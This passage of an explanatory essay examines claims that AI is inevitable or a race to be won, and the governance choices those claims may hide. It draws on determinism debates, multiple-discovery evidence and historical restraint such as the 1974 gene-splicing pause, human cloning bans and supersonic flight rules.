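# AI as inevitable progress or a race to be won: what these narratives claim and which governance choices they may hide

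## What the narratives say and what critics object to

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that perform tasks such as writing, programming, recognising images and planning. Public interest rose sharply after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the computing facilities that train such systems. Executives, officials and commentators often describe AI's future development as unstoppable, as the next stage of human progress, or as a race that one country must win. Critics reply that this talk distracts people from decisions they could still make about whether to build a system, what kind to build, how fast and under whose control. The dispute is partly about how technology develops and partly about who ought to decide, and it is easy to confuse the two questions.

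The plainest recent statement of the claim that nobody can stop AI comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, published on the company's website, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write that "Autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created". (An agent is an AI system that carries out whole tasks by itself.) They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People may put up barriers that delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. This argument assumes that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled, at least roughly, what people will build, and that a law or a public refusal can only postpone it. They also argue that full automation would be good, and they end with a job advertisement for software engineers.

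President Donald Trump gave a short version of the progress narrative on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI, which he prefers to call superintelligence, "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. He added that it had some bad elements, which people must manage carefully. To agree with him, his audience has to accept that AI belongs with inventions like the steam engine, that such inventions have on the whole brought progress, and that this progress will continue. Someone who accepts all this can still ask for caution, as Trump did, but it becomes harder to ask whether to have AI at all, because the question sounds like an objection to progress.

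The race narrative has official standing in the United States. In *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the plan's longer introduction, the administration compares this race with the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards (annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). A reader has to accept that there is one contest with a finishing line, and that coming second would be worse than whatever the country gives up to come first. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, objected that without knowing where the race leads, nobody can tell when the country has won it or whether winning is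 worth the losses along the way.

Speakers often combine these claims, though they conflict in places. A country can lose a race, and the Action Plan describes the opportunity as America's "to seize, or to lose", but Barnett and colleagues think humanity will get roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now. The administration also promised that AI would complement American workers' jobs rather than replace them, a hope that Barnett and colleagues consider mistaken, at least in the long run.

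Much of the talk is milder than either text. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that some future progress is "already locked in" because companies are paying for the computers that will train the next systems. His claim depends on how people have chosen to spend money, so it is much weaker than a claim based on the laws of physics. Clark's colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026, in a line Quartz quoted, that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Amodei meant this as a warning, but his wording leaves out who would hand over that power, and his own company is one of the few that could.

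### Determinism, narratives and imaginaries

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Someone can hold either of these claims without the other. "Soft" determinists say only that technology pushes strongly in some direction. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, a self-described "technodeterminist" holds that one can predict much about a society from how it produces its goods. The writer says scholars of science and technology use the word as a term of abuse. The writer also complains that Barnett and colleagues argue at length for determinism but support the idea that the automated world will be good with only a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence.

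*Resisting Deterministic Thinking* summarizes determinism as "if x, then y", meaning that a given action must lead to a given outcome. The outcome can be good or bad, so someone who is certain that AI will ruin everyone is as much a determinist as someone who is certain that it will make everyone rich. An inevitability claim applies this thinking to AI's own development. It is a claim that some AI development will happen whatever anyone decides. A forecast that firms will probably build a certain system under present laws is not an inevitability claim.

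A narrative is an account of events with actors, a direction and an expected end. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that narratives about AI affect which questions and judgements seem possible, and through these how AI is designed, used and regulated. He also objects to the term "AI" itself, which people use for anything from statistics and phone apps to robots, a habit he labels "Zeitgeist AI". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies. Even if the term is only loose, a claim such as "Nobody can stop AI" is unclear. It might refer to chatbots, to military drones or to software that could replace any worker, and stopping each of these would be a different task.

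Some narratives gain the backing of institutions. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and technology, introduced the term sociotechnical imaginary for a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology, and that institutions support and officials act out in public. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, where the reactors were much alike. The US government imagined itself as the responsible regulator that contains a dangerous technology, while South Korean leaders imagined the atom as a means of national development. The term is neutral, since a shared vision can be good or bad. It distinguishes a government that calls AI a race from a columnist who does the same. The Action Plan pairs the race narrative with a list of tasks for named federal departments.

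### Four choices

A governance choice is a decision that a public body, a company or the public can make about whether to develop AI, how fast, in what form and under whose control.

The first choice is whether to build a system or use it for a given purpose. *L'Intelligence Artificielle, c'est la Guerre* (2026), an essay that draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, makes this point by contrasting AI ethics, which deals with how to build, with AI politics, which deals with why and for whom. It includes a call for a social right to refuse a technology entirely. Speed is a separate choice, because a country can decide to have a technology but delay it. The options range from holding back one product for a few weeks to an international halt.

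Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to illustrate the choice between kinds of technology. Engineers can give a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm, or they can build a humanoid robot that cleans alone. Barnett and colleagues expect the robot to win because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose between such options through differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others.

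Control concerns who makes the other decisions and who answers for them. In the Action Plan, the administration said it wanted the private sector to lead innovation and that whether to release a model openly, so that anyone can download and modify it, is "fundamentally up to the developer". Another government might have left that decision to a regulator, and either arrangement is a choice about who has control.

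A speaker can treat one of these matters as settled and leave others open. Barnett and colleagues treat it as settled that people will build machines to replace human workers rather than assist them. They allow that governments may delay or regulate this, and they leave readers to decide whether to hasten automation themselves or wait for others to do it. The Trump administration treats the arrival of powerful AI as given, but it wants that AI to be developed faster and to be American, mostly private, helpful to workers and free of what it regards as ideological bias. The Action Plan therefore does contain choices, and the fair complaint is that its drafters presented them as things the race requires.

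### The critics' charge, step by step

Critics seldom lay out their case in order. Put together from several of them, it runs like this:

1. People who use these narratives present as fixed a course of development that could still go otherwise.
2. Listeners who believe them lose sight of the alternatives.
3. Identifiable firms and states benefit when the alternatives drop out of sight.
4. Therefore some decisions go unmade, and a few people make the others for everybody.

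The critics' argument starts with two factual claims, that people present the course of AI as inevitable and that it could in fact go otherwise. Anyone can check the first by reading what people write about AI. The second is a question for history and economics and is much harder to settle. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's newsletter essay *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, argues that people see only the technologies that won and wrongly assume that there was no other path. Barnett and colleagues deny that other paths of any importance exist. If they are right, there is little choice to hide about whether AI will replace workers, although there might still be choices about speed and control.

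The claim about listeners is also factual, but it concerns minds and politics. It describes foreclosure, in which an option drops out of serious consideration without anyone weighing and rejecting it. Polls, experiments and records of actual decisions could support or undermine this claim. The wording of the narratives is not enough to establish it, because a person who hears that something is inevitable may shrug, start to prepare or get angry.

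Who benefits from these narratives is also a factual question. The Convivial Society essay notes that Ohio State has made AI use compulsory under an "AI Fluency" initiative and Purdue has made AI competency a condition of graduating, while such institutions stand to receive substantial funds from firms such as OpenAI and Google. The essay calls this "manufactured inevitability" and points out how odd it is that people who profess to be sure of AI's triumph spend so much money and power to bring it about. Industry's welcome for the Action Plan points in a similar direction. In reactions collected by the American Presidency Project, an online archive, Mike Wirth, who runs the oil company Chevron, praised the plan's help with permits, data centres and energy, and placed AI in a line of industrial eras in which America had triumphed. None of this proves a motive, and a prediction that benefits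 the people making it may still be true.

The conclusion that so few should not decide for so many combines a fact about how many people took part with a value judgement, which critics usually take for granted, that people whose lives a technology will change ought to have a say in it. Someone could accept all the facts and still prefer that experts, owners or an elected president decide quickly. Critics also make a judgement about responsibility. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because those who believe in it no longer feel answerable for what they do. The other side makes its own value judgements, including that full automation is desirable and that American dominance is worth the sacrifices it requires. Jan Kulveit, an especially harsh critic of Barnett and colleagues, thinks they ignore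 the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together, and he finds their argument that the outcome would be good misleading.

### An old debate and the dispute of 2026

The argument is much older than AI. In the early twentieth century, the American economist Thorstein Veblen held that machine industry trains people to think in its own terms and that customs and institutions lag behind. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further in a 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*. He argued that the search for the most efficient method in every field had escaped human direction and begun to reshape politics and morals. The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ellul's theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) but put much of the blame on people who let technologies rearrange their lives without paying attention. In *Prophets of Inevitability*,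 published in MIT Technology Review in 1998, he attacked the language of inevitability itself. Household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of gas, he wrote, because of the power industry's influence over consumers decades earlier, not because electricity made it necessary. He warned that if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, it probably will become so. He also claimed that historians and sociologists of technology now found talk of necessity laughable, which was too sweeping, since softer forms of determinism still have defenders who think them obviously right.

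In 2026 some of the people whom critics accuse of presenting AI as inevitable began calling for a slowdown. On 12 September Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to Superville and Tang (2026) in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. His former AI adviser David Sacks argued that firms frightened by their own models can hold them back without anyone's permission, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks's argument leaves the pace to each company, whereas Amodei wants a slowdown required by law. In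 a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and he argued that only legislation could make every firm comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

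## What "inevitable" can mean and whether the claim holds

People who call AI inevitable can mean at least four things, and they would need different evidence for each.

In its strongest sense, "inevitable" means that AI will come whatever anyone does. Barnett and colleagues hold this view. In a weaker sense, it means that AI will come unless many people act together, because if one company stops, others will carry on. Amodei reasons this way when he argues for a law that would slow every firm.

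Others who call AI inevitable mean only that it is very likely under present incentives. This is a forecast, and a new tax, subsidy or liability rule could change it.

Still others mean that AI is already too far along to reverse. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, found versions of this claim in business, science, teaching and defence, where promoters tell people that the time for doubt has passed. His counterexample was smartphones, which also seemed unavoidable until American school districts began to ban them over evidence that they harm teenagers' mental health. The bans changed where children may use phones, but phones are still widely used. The claim is correct for some kinds of AI, such as open-weight models, which developers cannot take back once people have downloaded them.

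If true, each meaning would settle a different part of the four choices.

| What the speaker means | Whether to build it | How fast | What kind | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will come whatever anyone does | Settled | Open, unless the speaker also fixes a date | Open, unless the speaker also fixes the design | Open |
| It will come unless many act together | Settled for one firm or state alone, open for a large enough group | One actor may gain a little time, a group much more | Open | Open |
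| It is very likely under present incentives | Open to anyone who can change the incentives | Open | Open | Open |
| It is too far along to reverse | Settled for what exists, open for what comes next | Open for what comes next | Costly to change once people have built around it | Costly to change once people have built around it |

These meanings are easy to confuse. Evidence that firms have strong reasons to build a system supports a forecast that they will build it. To conclude that nobody need discuss whether to have the system, a speaker must show that it will come whatever anyone does.

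### Nature and the order of invention

Several writers have supplied parts of a case for the boldest meaning of "inevitable." Their combined argument is roughly that nature fixes the order in which people can invent things, and that once an invention becomes possible, someone soon makes it. Societies that refuse a powerful invention lose out to those that adopt it. AI is such an invention, so people will build it, including AI that replaces workers altogether.

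In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology advances in a fixed order, so a society has to master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. He pointed out that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. He also thought that inventors hardly ever leap ahead (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700) and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years later. He said these points made the idea plausible but did not prove it.

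Heilbroner explained the pattern by arguing that people cannot build what they do not yet understand or what their workshops cannot make. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but no one could build one that did useful work until founders could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even then, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder.

These constraints explain well why nobody could have had a machine much earlier than they did, but they explain much less about which machine people end up with. To show that inventions arrive in clusters, Heilbroner quoted a count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive, so someone who knew that flying machines were coming would still not have known which kind. *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who similarly found that engineers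 could have turned the basic discoveries about electric power into several different sets of machines. It also applies the point to institutions, since merchants could have handled mass shipments of grain about as well without the grain elevators and futures market that Chicago developed.

Barnett and colleagues reply that societies with no contact converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he met people who had independently developed irrigation, cities on a grid, the concept of zero, currency and professional armies. They add that octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes. But they describe the similarities very broadly, and they concede that writing appeared on clay in one place and on bark paper in another. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects cases of surprising divergence between premodern societies, instead emphasizes that the workable branches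 are "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume", though it acknowledges that readers may doubt how much such cases tell us about modern technology. The meeting of 1519 also shows how much timing can matter. The Aztecs might eventually have developed steel and gunpowder, but the Spaniards already had both.

Heilbroner thought that technology did little to determine who holds power. The Soviet Union used much the same machines as the capitalist countries. He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether a capitalist or a commissar would be in charge of them.

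### Does independent discovery fix the date?

The best evidence that someone soon takes each possible step is the long list of inventions that people made twice. Barnett and colleagues give three examples. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom they quote, considered such multiple discoveries normal in science and thought single discoveries needed explaining.

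Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* makes the same case about the theory of evolution. Kelly argues that if both Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had died young, another naturalist would have reached the theory, though nobody else would have written it up in the same way.

These cases are strong evidence that few inventions depend on one person, but weak evidence about when an invention will appear. The inventors in all three examples worked in countries that granted patents and where many others were working on similar problems. The cases therefore show what happens when one searcher drops out and the rest keep looking, not what would happen if governments removed the reward for everybody at once. The list is also biased, because historians can easily notice an invention that two people made in the same year, while nobody records the inventions that people could have made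 for decades and did not. The seatbelt is one example. Allan Dafoe, whose work is discussed below, thinks people could in principle have invented it before the car, but drivers waited decades for it.

Invention does not guarantee use either. According to Heilbroner, the system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then, independently, in England, but it did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

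In February 2025 Dafoe, a social scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, gave a more careful version of the argument about AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors) long before the method had much impact, because computing cost too much. If they had missed the idea, cheap computing would later have let any PhD student try it out. So a breakthrough cannot come before people can afford the computing, and it is unlikely to come long after. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

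The early end of this window is well supported. The late end depends on whether computing keeps getting cheaper and whether anyone who wants it can get it, and both depend on what companies invest and what governments permit. Even if a PhD student can rediscover an idea, they might not be able to train a frontier model. The two years before GPT-4 are a single case of how long it took a company that wanted to spend the money.

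### Bostrom's conjecture

Independent discovery may support only a claim about the long run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes such a claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless people more or less give up scientific and technological work, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that any technology could give them within physical laws and material limits. He reasoned that even a capability nobody pursues will become easy to gain as general knowledge and instruments improve, until "even a tiny effort will succeed".

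Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so hard that people never develop it, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. A permanent, successful ban would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail assumes what needs to be proved.

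The conjecture is also much weaker than the claim made by Barnett and colleagues, who hold that people will develop the same technologies in roughly the same order and way. Bostrom thought that research funding could bring some capabilities sooner than others. He allowed that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all. He added that the results could depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and on individual choices, and that people who gain a capability need not use it. He set no date, so the conjecture is compatible with machines doing all human work in 2035 or in 2400.

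### Competition as the force behind adoption

To get from "eventually" to "soon", defenders of inevitability need something that pushes people. Dafoe looked for it in his doctoral work on technological determinism, a label he found covered several different ideas. Planners can build politics into technology, as when they gave Paris long straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach rioters. Large systems can gain momentum, so Americans who have spread their cities out for cars find it hard to return to dense, walkable centres. Inventions can have unintended consequences. And over centuries, transport gets faster and buildings get taller without any single person planning it. These long trends bear most directly on whether AI must come, and Dafoe wanted a mechanism that would explain them.

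Dafoe's answer was military and economic competition. Opponents of determinism say that technology merely opens a door and people decide whether to go through, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that competition "forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, its rivals must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and the Japanese did without guns for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

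This is good evidence that a society cannot refuse a decisive military technology for ever while stronger rivals use it, but also that the refusal can last for two centuries. As the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, the sea protected Japan, and a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less time. Other research also supports the view that the pressure varies. Christopher Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* gives an earlier, probabilistic version of the argument, in which more advanced technology raises a state's chance of surviving. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states and rivalry is stronger. *Engines of power*, which Dafoe co-wrote, finds that electricity took many decades to spread through armed forces, and that how fully they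 used it depended on the engineers and factories of the civilian economy. AI may spread faster than electricity did, but nobody can work out how fast from the mechanism alone.

Dafoe also acknowledged that because wars are rare, competition mostly works through what people expect their rivals to do, so an observer could just as well say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives them. He compared this anticipation to a wind tunnel, in which engineers learn which wings will fail without crashing any planes. The comparison holds only if leaders' beliefs about their rivals are about as accurate as a wind tunnel's simulation of flight. A government that wrongly believes a rival is racing will feel the same pressure as one that is right.

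For Barnett and colleagues' claim to hold, competition must also favour AI that replaces workers. Their cleaning robot has an advantage because it needs no worker beside it, but firms also consider prices. Heilbroner noted that labour-saving machines are not readily adopted where labour is cheap and plentiful, and that engineers design machines to suit the wages and schooling of the workforce. Governments influence both wages and schooling, and they could also shift firms' choices by taxing robots or subsidising tools for workers, though perhaps not enough to overcome a very large difference in cost.

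They argue that known cases of restraint required little sacrifice. People could refuse nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and human cloning would take decades to give any country an edge. They conclude that prevention fails whenever a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The rule is sensible, but its defenders must be able to say beforehand which technologies meet the condition. If they decide afterwards, they can explain away any successful ban by saying that the technology did not offer such advantages.

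### How many could build it

"Someone else will do it" is a safer prediction when there are many others. Suppose each of *n* capable developers independently has the same chance *p* of building some system within ten years. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 20 per cent, this comes to 99.9 per cent with 30 developers and 49 per cent with three. The formula leaves out two effects that matter most when there are few developers. Real developers watch each other, so one company's start may push the others to begin, and one law that covers them all may stop them together.

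Frontier AI looks more like the case with few developers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) lists seven American technology companies, including Nvidia, and a handful of other corporations as controlling leading AI research, backed by banks, venture investors and government agencies. In China the state puts vast resources into AI, partly for military purposes. Barnett and colleagues needed the sales of only one chip company to estimate when there was enough computing power for GPT-4, which also suggests that the field depends on few companies.

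Government policy helped produce this concentration. Jedlička traces it from the Pentagon's funding of the early internet, through research spending and tax relief in the 1990s and 2000s, to the companies and entrepreneurs who grew rich in that period and later funded OpenAI. Different policies might have led to a different industry. Because the industry is concentrated, a government that wants to slow the training of the largest models has only a few companies to deal with.

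Most of the failed bans that Barnett and colleagues describe concerned things fairly easy to copy. Catholic monarchs could not control what printers printed, and smugglers carried the designs of British machines abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for officials, but this failed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Training a frontier model takes far more than copying a program, but running an open-weight model that somebody else has trained is much closer to copying, so governments have a better chance of controlling a model before its release than after. Their time may also be limited, because if computing keeps getting cheaper, thirty organisations may later be able to train what only three can train now.

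### A capability in 2030 or 2036

Suppose the leading developer will build an AI system in 2030 that can run a chemistry laboratory without staff. If that developer stops, the next one will build one in 2036. With these illustrative dates, "someone will build it" is true whatever the leader does.

The leader's choice still makes a large difference. If safety researchers need until 2033 to find a reliable way to check such a system, one built in 2030 arrives three years too early, while one built in 2036 arrives three years after they have finished. Waiting also gives legislators six more years to write rules. The next developer may be a defence ministry instead of a private company, or it may build a system that helps chemists and leaves them in charge. Delay can also do harm. If the laboratory would find a cure in its first year, patients would get it in 2037 instead of 2031. Whether the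 delay is worthwhile depends on values and risks, and the fact that the system will exist by 2040 in any case does not settle the question.

The length of the delay depends on how close the other developers are. If the leader would get there at the start of 2030 and the others in mid-2030, 2031 and 2036, the leader stopping alone would delay it by half a year. A six-year delay would require the next two developers to stop as well. The others' dates could also change, since those who rely on the leader's published results would slow down without them, but some might speed up because first place was now open.

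Wiblin suggested a moderate view of electric cars: it may never have been practical to choose them over petrol cars in the 1920s, but good ones might have arrived five or ten years earlier if people had invested in them. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that claims about technological paths not taken are probably often exaggerated, because the technology that won usually had better costs and benefits. Both could accept that a technology's arrival date can shift by several years.

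This matters for responsibility. Drago calls the view of Barnett and colleagues "technocalvinism", which he defines as a belief that technological development is beyond human control, "leaving you blameless for your actions". On the dates above, the leading developer is responsible for the system existing in 2031 and for whatever good or harm it does before 2036, but not for the system existing in 2040.

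### What people cannot choose

Some critics of inevitability make the opposite mistake. In his MIT Technology Review column, Winner wrote that technological change is a field of negotiation and conflict in which "nothing is historically necessary". His refrigerator example supports a narrower claim. The influence of power companies may explain why refrigerators use electric motors, but not why household refrigerators didn't exist in 1700.

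Dafoe thinks that scholars reach such conclusions partly because of their methods. Those who study one invention closely see engineers arguing and changing their minds and conclude that people choose, while those who study several centuries see trends that no individual could change and lean towards determinism. He compares the dispute to one about what causes waves. Suppose some scientists have shown that wind makes ripples and others that falling rocks do, and then someone notices that high water follows the Moon. The other scientists would be wrong to dismiss this only because nobody yet knows how the Moon could cause it. The analogy is fair, but it does not show that any particular trend in AI is like the tide.

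Dafoe warns that people who believe everything is open may waste effort in places where competitors will simply undo their work. He considers differential technological development, which Drago recommends, important and says the whole field of AI safety depends on it, but he also thinks it is very difficult. People who try it must find two technical paths that would both work, and anyone who could reliably do that could make a fortune in business. Then they must predict the consequences of each path, including the later inventions it would make possible. Jedlička, who criticises determinism, still credits determinists with taking physical limits seriously, such as the energy that AI systems in robots and other machines will need.

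Many real choices are difficult but possible. In Hughes's history of electricity, as Dafoe retells it, the British kept small local power stations for decades because these suited their idea of democracy, until the extra cost became too great around the Second World War. Dafoe advises asking, before a country invests heavily in new infrastructure, whether the investment will make it harder to change course later.

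Heilbroner thought the force of technology varies from one period to another and is strongest when technical change has sped up while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". In 1967 he expected people to keep worrying about machines making history until they had far more public control over technology than any country then had.

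## Technologies that were stopped, slowed or confined

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, argues that people have chosen to hold back many useful technologies, which is evidence against the claim that nobody can stop one. She lists valuable technologies that she believes were held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking and a great deal of medical research. For example, the US drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Other technologies were delayed without anyone objecting. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces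 are weaker than most people think.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas described dozens of technologies that states or firms delayed or abandoned, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet "internet" and a 10-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller. Elsewhere he said his working list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. Some of his explanations are doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the limited batteries of the time explain it at least as well.

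Maas argues that even a long list is probably too short, because people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But these lists are also biased in the opposite direction, because the people who compiled them were looking for restraint. Some of the listed technologies may have been unprofitable, and believers in inevitability never claimed that unprofitable technologies would be built. The lists also omit failed attempts at restraint, so nobody can use them to calculate how often restraint works.

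AI Impacts tries to exclude unprofitable cases by definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports that the group has investigated only three cases so far. Weapons, genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans are on a separate list of plausible cases that it has not checked.

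### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that tumour genes from a virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg put off some of his experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. Other laboratories went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

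In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments voluntarily. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the request covered only experiments that gave bacteria a kind of resistance they did not already have, and experiments that linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied. Both helped organise the effort, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the National Library of Medicine gives the same account.

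The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed, with some dissent, to resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued these in July 1976. Researchers had to match the precautions to the danger, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For riskier work they also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold the money. Private companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall,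 2025).

The pause slowed research only briefly, although some experiments, such as putting the insulin gene into bacteria, had to wait several years for approved safe strains. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, researchers had carried out millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and most such work no longer needed special rules. The risk that led scientists to pause turned out to be very small, but in 1974 they had almost no data from which to judge it.

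The scientists tried only to delay gene splicing, so the case is weak evidence about permanent bans. It does show that competing researchers can stop together, at least for a while, when respected colleagues ask them to and nobody expects to lose much by waiting. *Trust in Science* finds a similar sequence after the arrival of CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, when scientists called for a ban on certain uses and then held a larger conference. Despite that norm, someone in China used CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it, as Grace mentions.

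### Human cloning

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but there is still no credible report of a cloned human, according to a list of restrained technologies posted by Thierry (2026), who researches the climate movement. In 2007, the barrister Brendan Tobin told the news agency IPS, "Human clones are absolutely inevitable." He had just co-written a United Nations University report, which found that nearly every nation opposed human cloning and more than 50 had made it illegal.

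Governments have restrained the cloning of people without a treaty, mainly through national laws and general disapproval. They all agreed that nobody should clone a baby, according to *Variations and voids*, but they disagreed bitterly about cloning embryos for research. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question for two years. The declaration that followed in 2005 was not binding, and *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) calls its wording ambiguous. UNESCO later attempted a convention but had made no practical progress by 2017. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, published in September 2026, still describes an international consensus against cloning people.

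Cloning works in other mammals, but badly. *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies* (Samiec, 2024) lists 25 cloned mammal species, with success rates of 0.1 to 5 per cent. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) transferred 325 embryos into 65 surrogate mothers to produce five monkeys, one for every 13 surrogates (*Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*). *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* reports abnormal development in cloned embryos. If cloning worked about as poorly in humans, producing one baby might take a dozen or more women, most of whom would have failed pregnancies, and the child might be ill.

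Most countries gave up very little by banning human cloning. Tobin thought infertile couples might welcome it, but they had other treatments with much higher success rates. Human cloning is good evidence that a confident prediction of inevitability can be wrong for decades. It is weaker evidence that people will refuse something valuable, since doctors would probably have refused to clone people even without the laws and disgust. Grace puts more weight on the fact that countries hold back from genetically altering people in general, even though she thinks doing so would make those countries more competitive.

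### Supersonic airliners and modified crops

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. Congress ended the funding in 1971, and Boeing laid off thousands of workers. In 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. The ban has held for 53 years, Thierry notes, and officials are only now easing it for jets quiet enough to pass a noise test.

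Britain and France built their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The American decision didn't stop other countries from building such an aircraft, but the overland ban closed some routes on which Concorde might have made money. Concorde also used a lot of fuel, and airlines bought very few. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Supersonic travel might have stayed a niche business even without a ban, and nobody can say how much of its failure was due to the noise rules.

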